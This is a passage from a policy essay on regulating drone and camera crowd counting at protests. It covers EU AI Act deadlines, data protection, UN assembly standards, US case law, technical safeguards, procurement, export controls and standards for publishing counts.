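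The second row of the table shows a gap in the rules. Software could track a marcher by her red scarf from the square to her front door without using biometric data. A counter that recognises the same face at two cameras to estimate total attendance is harder to classify. It uses biometric data, but not to identify anyone, so it might also fall outside the high-risk list.

### The dates moved

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses discussed here, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk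 systems.

The delay matters most for searches of recorded video. Under the Act, police who use face recognition to search for a particular suspect will need approval from a court or an administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. They won't need it to first identify a suspect from facts directly linked to an offence. This rule is one of the duties that Parliament and the member states postponed. The ban on live identification was not postponed and has applied since February 2025.

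The Act's rules apply to a high-risk system already in use before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that installs a face-search program in November 2027 could therefore run it unchanged for more than two and a half years before the high-risk rules applied.

Existing data protection law covers the video rather than the software. If somebody could recognise a marcher in the footage, it is personal data, even if the software reports only a number. Cities, transport companies and universities must follow the General Data Protection Regulation, and police must follow a separate directive. Both require a lawful purpose, no more data than that purpose needs, and a limit on how long anyone keeps the data. National law can demand more, and France needed a special law for its density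 alerts even though the software identified nobody.

Safeguards are weakest when footage is reused. Police who filmed a march for crowd safety may use the same video to investigate a crime if national law allows it and the use is necessary and proportionate. Independent counters that keep recognisable pictures of a rally, such as universities, also need a legal basis, although member states must make allowances for journalism and academic work.

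### United Nations standards

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly in the countries that have ratified it, including the United States, France and Brazil. China has signed but not ratified it, though the covenant applies in Hong Kong.

In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, explained in General Comment 37 how it interprets this right. The committee accepts that surveillance can help detect threats of violence. But it holds that police may never gather information to intimidate participants, and that people in a public place still have a right to privacy, which facial recognition can violate. It also wants independent oversight of any decision to collect, share or keep personal information about peaceful protesters.

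The comment's rules on dispersal and monitoring matter more for counting. Police may disperse a peaceful assembly only in exceptional cases, and if the reason is disruption, the disruption must be "serious and sustained". An alert that 200 people have gathered falls far short of that standard. Authorities also may not ban or unduly limit the work of journalists, human rights defenders and others who monitor assemblies. An independent crowd counter could reasonably claim this protection, although the comment does not mention counting.

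The UN's 2024 *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials* turns these principles into practical guidance for police before, during and after a protest. It calls for digital monitoring to have a clear legal basis, to be necessary and proportionate, and to have independent oversight. The protocol is guidance, so a police force can ignore it without breaking the law. It is most useful as a source of wording for national laws and police manuals.

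### The United States

No federal statute sets general limits on how police may film or count a protest from a drone or a street camera. In two cases in the 1980s, the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a fenced back garden from a plane and a greenhouse from a helicopter without a warrant. People marching down a public street can expect less protection than the property owners in those cases.

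Courts have been stricter about tracking people over time. Baltimore police used planes that photographed most of the city for about 12 hours a day. Each person appeared only as a dot, but analysts could follow a dot from place to place. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to track people with these pictures. One drone flight over one march probably involves far less tracking.

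It is also hard to challenge a camera using the constitutional rights to speech and assembly. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court held that courts could not hear a claim that the mere existence of an army programme for watching political activity deterred people from taking part. Someone who stays home from a march because of a camera would need to show a more specific harm. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts federal records of how individuals exercise their speech and assembly rights, but it exempts authorised law enforcement and does not cover local police. It also does not apply to a headcount, because a headcount is not a record about an individual.

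Illinois amended its drone law in 2023, after a gunman attacked a Fourth of July parade. Police may now use drones to assess crowd size and density at parades and festivals, but the definition of those events excludes political protests. This exclusion is sensible, though it also denies protesters any safety benefit the drones provide.

### Safeguards inside the camera

The most protective design counts people inside the camera, sends out only the number and deletes the video immediately. But then nobody can recheck the count, as in Hong Kong in 2019.

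Keeping a small random sample of frames would solve most of this problem. Five hours of video at one frame a second is 18,000 frames. The camera could keep 100 of them at random and send them to an independent custodian, who would have people count the heads. If the software's error typically varies by 15 per cent from frame to frame, the sample would measure its average error to within about 3 percentage points. The camera would still delete more than 99 per cent of the frames.

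On-device counting fails as a safeguard if deletion is only a setting that the operator or supplier can change remotely. Deletion also needs testing. *P2-VGAN* describes a system that reduces people to moving stick figures so that it needn't store or transmit the pictures. Its developers did not test whether the pictures were securely erased from memory, and they acknowledge that body proportions and gait can identify people even from stick figures.

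Limiting the resolution is harder to undo, because no software update can add detail the camera didn't record. A long-used standard for surveillance cameras recommends 25 pixels per metre to detect a person and 250 to identify a stranger. A drone photograph 4,000 pixels wide that covers 100 metres of street has 40 pixels per metre, which is enough to mark heads but less than a sixth of the detail recommended for identification.

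The operator can still fly lower or fit a longer lens. At about a sixth of the height, the same camera would reach 250 pixels per metre. The Baltimore planes also show that police can follow a person who appears only as a dot. Low resolution makes the count less accurate, especially at the back of a dense crowd.

Thermal sensors record little of a person's ordinary appearance, so they are a good choice for a doorway or an alley at night. But in a packed crowd, neighbouring heads can merge into one warm patch. Researchers have also matched close-range thermal images of faces to ordinary photographs.

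### Limits on what the police keep and do

A retention limit stops police from searching the video months later. European data protection authorities expect a stronger justification for keeping surveillance footage longer than 72 hours. But software can compare thousands of faces with a database in minutes, so a 72-hour limit doesn't prevent a search on the evening of the march. The limit has to come with a rule on who may search the video and why.

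Short retention limits can also hurt protesters. A protester injured by an officer on Saturday may not find a lawyer until the following week. If the only exception is for evidence of crime, the police decide which clips to keep. It would be fairer to let anyone who was at the protest ask an independent custodian to preserve a clip.

If the police published their alert thresholds, outsiders could more easily judge whether an alert is really about safety. The threshold should be a density, not a headcount, but even a density is easy to manipulate. If the police draw a zone of 25 square metres round a speaker, 100 listeners inside it produce a reading of four people per square metre, even if the rest of the public square is empty. The police would also have to publish the size of the zone, how long the density must last to trigger an alert, and what officers do when the alert comes.

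Publishing all this would cost very little. A court or a journalist could later compare a commander's decision to clear the square with the published information, although publication wouldn't stop the commander from clearing it without an alert.

An independent auditor can check things that marchers can't see, such as whether anyone turned on face recognition. This requires a log that the police can't edit without detection. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so that changing or deleting an old entry leaves a hash that no longer matches. If officers misuse the system in one session out of every hundred, an auditor who checks 300 sessions at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

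Audits cost money and require skilled staff, and they fail when the police choose what the auditor sees. If a camera is missing from the auditor's list, the auditor will not know to check its logs. Audits also achieve little if nothing happens after a bad report, so the auditor needs the power to suspend the system.

### Purchasing rules

Some American cities, including Oakland and Seattle, require their councils to approve surveillance technology before the police acquire it, which gives the public a chance to object beforehand. A council can also use the contract to ban face recognition, require a vote on new functions and give auditors full access. Buying a camera without a face-recognition module is much safer than buying one with the module and promising not to use it.

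The main drawback is delay, and voters can lose patience with it. In 2024, San Francisco voters let police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

Purchasing rules also don't cover anything the police don't buy, such as free counting software for a drone they already own or access to private cameras that businesses share with them. An approval rule should therefore cover new uses of existing equipment as well as new equipment.

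### Export controls and sanctions

The United States added two Chinese companies, Hikvision in 2019 and CloudWalk in 2020, to its Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. American companies need a licence to sell most goods and technology to firms on the list. This can make it harder for a camera maker to get advanced chips, but it doesn't stop the company from selling cameras or Chinese police from using them.

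Crowd counting is difficult to regulate separately because companies sell it with identification tools. *Imagining machine vision* describes a promotional video in which CloudWalk lists crowd counting beside face recognition and person re-identification (finding the same person on another camera). A control on the whole company covers all three, while a control on crowd counting alone would also affect systems for stations and stadiums and would not cover the more dangerous products.

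The EU's export rules include a clause on unlisted surveillance technology that could contribute to repression, but they define this technology as equipment specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunication systems. A visible street camera that counts people does not fit that definition well.

Full financial sanctions would hurt a camera maker more than export controls would, but they would also affect the shops, schools and towns that already own its cameras and need security updates. And a company with a large domestic market can survive the loss of foreign customers. Export controls may still be worth having for face recognition, where they can keep the best components from an abusive police force, but they are a poor way to control headcounts.

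### Why controlling the model doesn't work

P2PNet is a dual-use model, meaning that it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes without being changed. Its developers published the code and the trained weights, the numbers that the network learned from its training photographs, so anyone can copy both. The network marks the same heads whether a newspaper is checking an organiser's claim or a police force is deciding when to clear the square.

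Developers could publish future models under licences that forbid police use. But they would have trouble discovering a breach by a police force that ran the model on its own computers, and even more trouble suing a foreign government. Developers could also stop publishing models. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, the family of detectors that the Hong Kong team used in 2019. He gave up computer-vision research in 2020 because of its military uses and its effect on privacy, but other researchers released the next version of YOLO about two months later.

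Keeping better crowd-counting software secret would hurt the public more than the police. A police force can pay a supplier to build it, while a university group or a local newspaper depends on free software.

### Papers, patents and ethics review

Some critics argue that the problem begins with the research. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer-vision conference, dated 1990 to 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

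The researchers first read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. They found that 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people, and that most dealt specifically with bodies or body parts. Only 1 per cent of each dealt exclusively with things unrelated to people. Papers often called people "objects", so a reader might not realise that a method for detecting objects also detected people.

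The team then searched all the patents for words that suggested surveillance. Of the papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 per cent in the 1990s to 79 per cent in the 2010s, and the number of such papers rose more than fivefold. Much of that growth came from patents citing more computer-vision papers of every kind. The total number of cited papers grew 3.5 times, from 664 to 2,327, while the share cited by surveillance patents grew 1.6 times.

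The word list is the study's weakest part. It includes "hand", "office", "street" and "security", which can appear in patents that have nothing to do with watching people. The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped some ambiguous words, such as "store", but they kept "hand". A paper counted if even one patent citing it contained a listed word. If each patent had a 30 per cent chance of containing one by accident, a paper cited by five patents would have an 83 per cent chance of being counted. Longer patents, or more citations per paper, could therefore explain some of the rise.

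The result from the close reading depends on a broad definition of surveillance, though not on the word list. Kalluri and colleagues include any gathering of data that can be connected to other people, and they put counting bodies in the same category as tracking them. By contrast, *Surveillance in the CV Literature*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concentrates on algorithms such as facial recognition that could be used to watch individuals or groups, and notes that they often have benign commercial uses. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the sociologist Jathan Sadowski wrote that the study by Kalluri and colleagues revealed close ties between academic research and surveillance by armies, police and companies.

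I would not read the study as evidence that crowd counting is harmful.

Computer-vision research mostly concerns people, and patent holders often cite it, but a citation doesn't prove that anybody built a product, let alone used it at a protest.

Ethics review could catch some problems early, but the usual kind would miss the use of crowd counting to monitor protests. American review boards protect the people researchers study, and under federal rules they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. Photographs that are already public often need no review. *Vision-Based People Counting and Tracking for Urban Environments* lists the principles that researchers usually propose, including informed consent, collecting little data and making it anonymous. Nobody can get informed consent from 45,000 people on an avenue, so researchers have to rely mainly on collecting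 less data.

A more useful review would ask what a project's method can do besides count people. Counting heads from high above gives police little help in identifying anyone, but recognising the same marcher at two cameras gives them much more. For methods that do this, reviewers could ask for evidence that nobody can use them to find a named person. Universities could make funding depend on the answers. Such a review could influence which tools researchers build, but not who uses the code once it is published or what they do with it.

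### Standards for public counts

Opinion pollsters offer a model for publishing crowd counts. Members of the British Polling Council have to disclose who paid for a poll, when they carried it out and how they chose the sample. Anyone who publishes a crowd count could similarly disclose:

- whether it is peak or total attendance, and at what time
- the area covered, marked on a map
- the images, with their times and the software's marks
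- the software, its confidence threshold and any manual corrections
- the full error range
- who paid for the count and who gave permission for it

A figure for total attendance would also need the survey questions and answers behind it.

The error range should include more than the software's error. Suppose the software has a typical error of 15 per cent, people outside the pictures add an uncertainty of 5 per cent, and the timing of the photographs adds another 5 per cent. If these errors are independent, the combined typical error is √(15² + 5² + 5²), or about 17 per cent. A 95 per cent range is roughly twice as wide, so a count of 45,000 becomes "about 30,000 to 60,000". Even a range this wide would have ruled out most of the claims that police and organisers made in Brazil.

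Counters should also announce in advance which events they plan to cover, and publish a list of those they couldn't cover, with the reasons. Otherwise they could drop counts that embarrassed their side, and readers wouldn't know when a campaign had refused a flight, as Lula's did in São Paulo.

News organisations can enforce most of this without a new law by refusing to lead with a figure that comes without a method. The full images might take a few days to prepare, so counters could publish the number, time, area and error range on the evening of the protest and the rest within a week.

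### Access to the air and the rooftops

Other safeguards don't help if counters can't see the crowd. A good rule would give independent counters a right to film any large public gathering from above, unless the authorities or organisers could show a specific danger. Organisers can reasonably object on grounds of safety or privacy, but the chance of a low count is a poor reason to object.

Because drones can fall on people, EU rules forbid flying them over assemblies without special authorisation, and US rules also restrict it. But a drone can film a crowd for counting without flying directly overhead. If it hovers 60 metres up and 60 metres to one side, its camera angle is 45 degrees below horizontal at the near edge of the crowd. On an avenue 40 metres wide, the angle at the far edge is about 31 degrees, which is still steep enough for a decent count. News organisations could also share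 one drone, as they already share television cameras, instead of each flying their own.

Rooftop cameras avoid the danger of a falling drone but cover less ground. If a camera on a 30-metre roof has to see the far side of the same avenue at an angle of 30 degrees or more, it can cover only about 66 metres of the avenue's length. Covering a kilometre would take about 15 roofs, with permission from each owner. Rooftop cameras could therefore realistically replace drones for a square or a short street, but not for a long march. When a president's security staff have a good reason to close the airspace, they could still let counters use a few official rooftops to at least check the crowd's density.

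The privacy objection is stronger. A drone with a good lens can film faces, and marchers on the ground can't tell whether it belongs to a university or the police. Publishing the pictures lets others check the count, but it also gives the pictures to employers and the police. Capping the resolution at 40 pixels per metre would keep faces unrecognisable while leaving heads about 8 pixels wide. A person who had seen another photograph of a marcher's distinctive coat might still recognise the marcher, so counters could blur the colours in the published copies and let an independent panel inspect the originals before deleting them.

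The same conditions should apply to every counter, whatever its politics. If a government decided who counted as independent, it could approve only groups that supported it. A public register of flights, a marking visible from the ground and the resolution cap would let marchers and journalists check a counter's behaviour instead. A group that broke the rules would lose its access.

Some organisers will still object, particularly where protesters face arrest. In those places a counter should respect a refusal, because even a small chance that the police seize the original pictures may be worse than not knowing the turnout. A presidential campaign holding a rally on a main avenue has a much weaker case for refusing, because it invites the press to film the crowd and usually publishes its own drone footage when the avenue is full.
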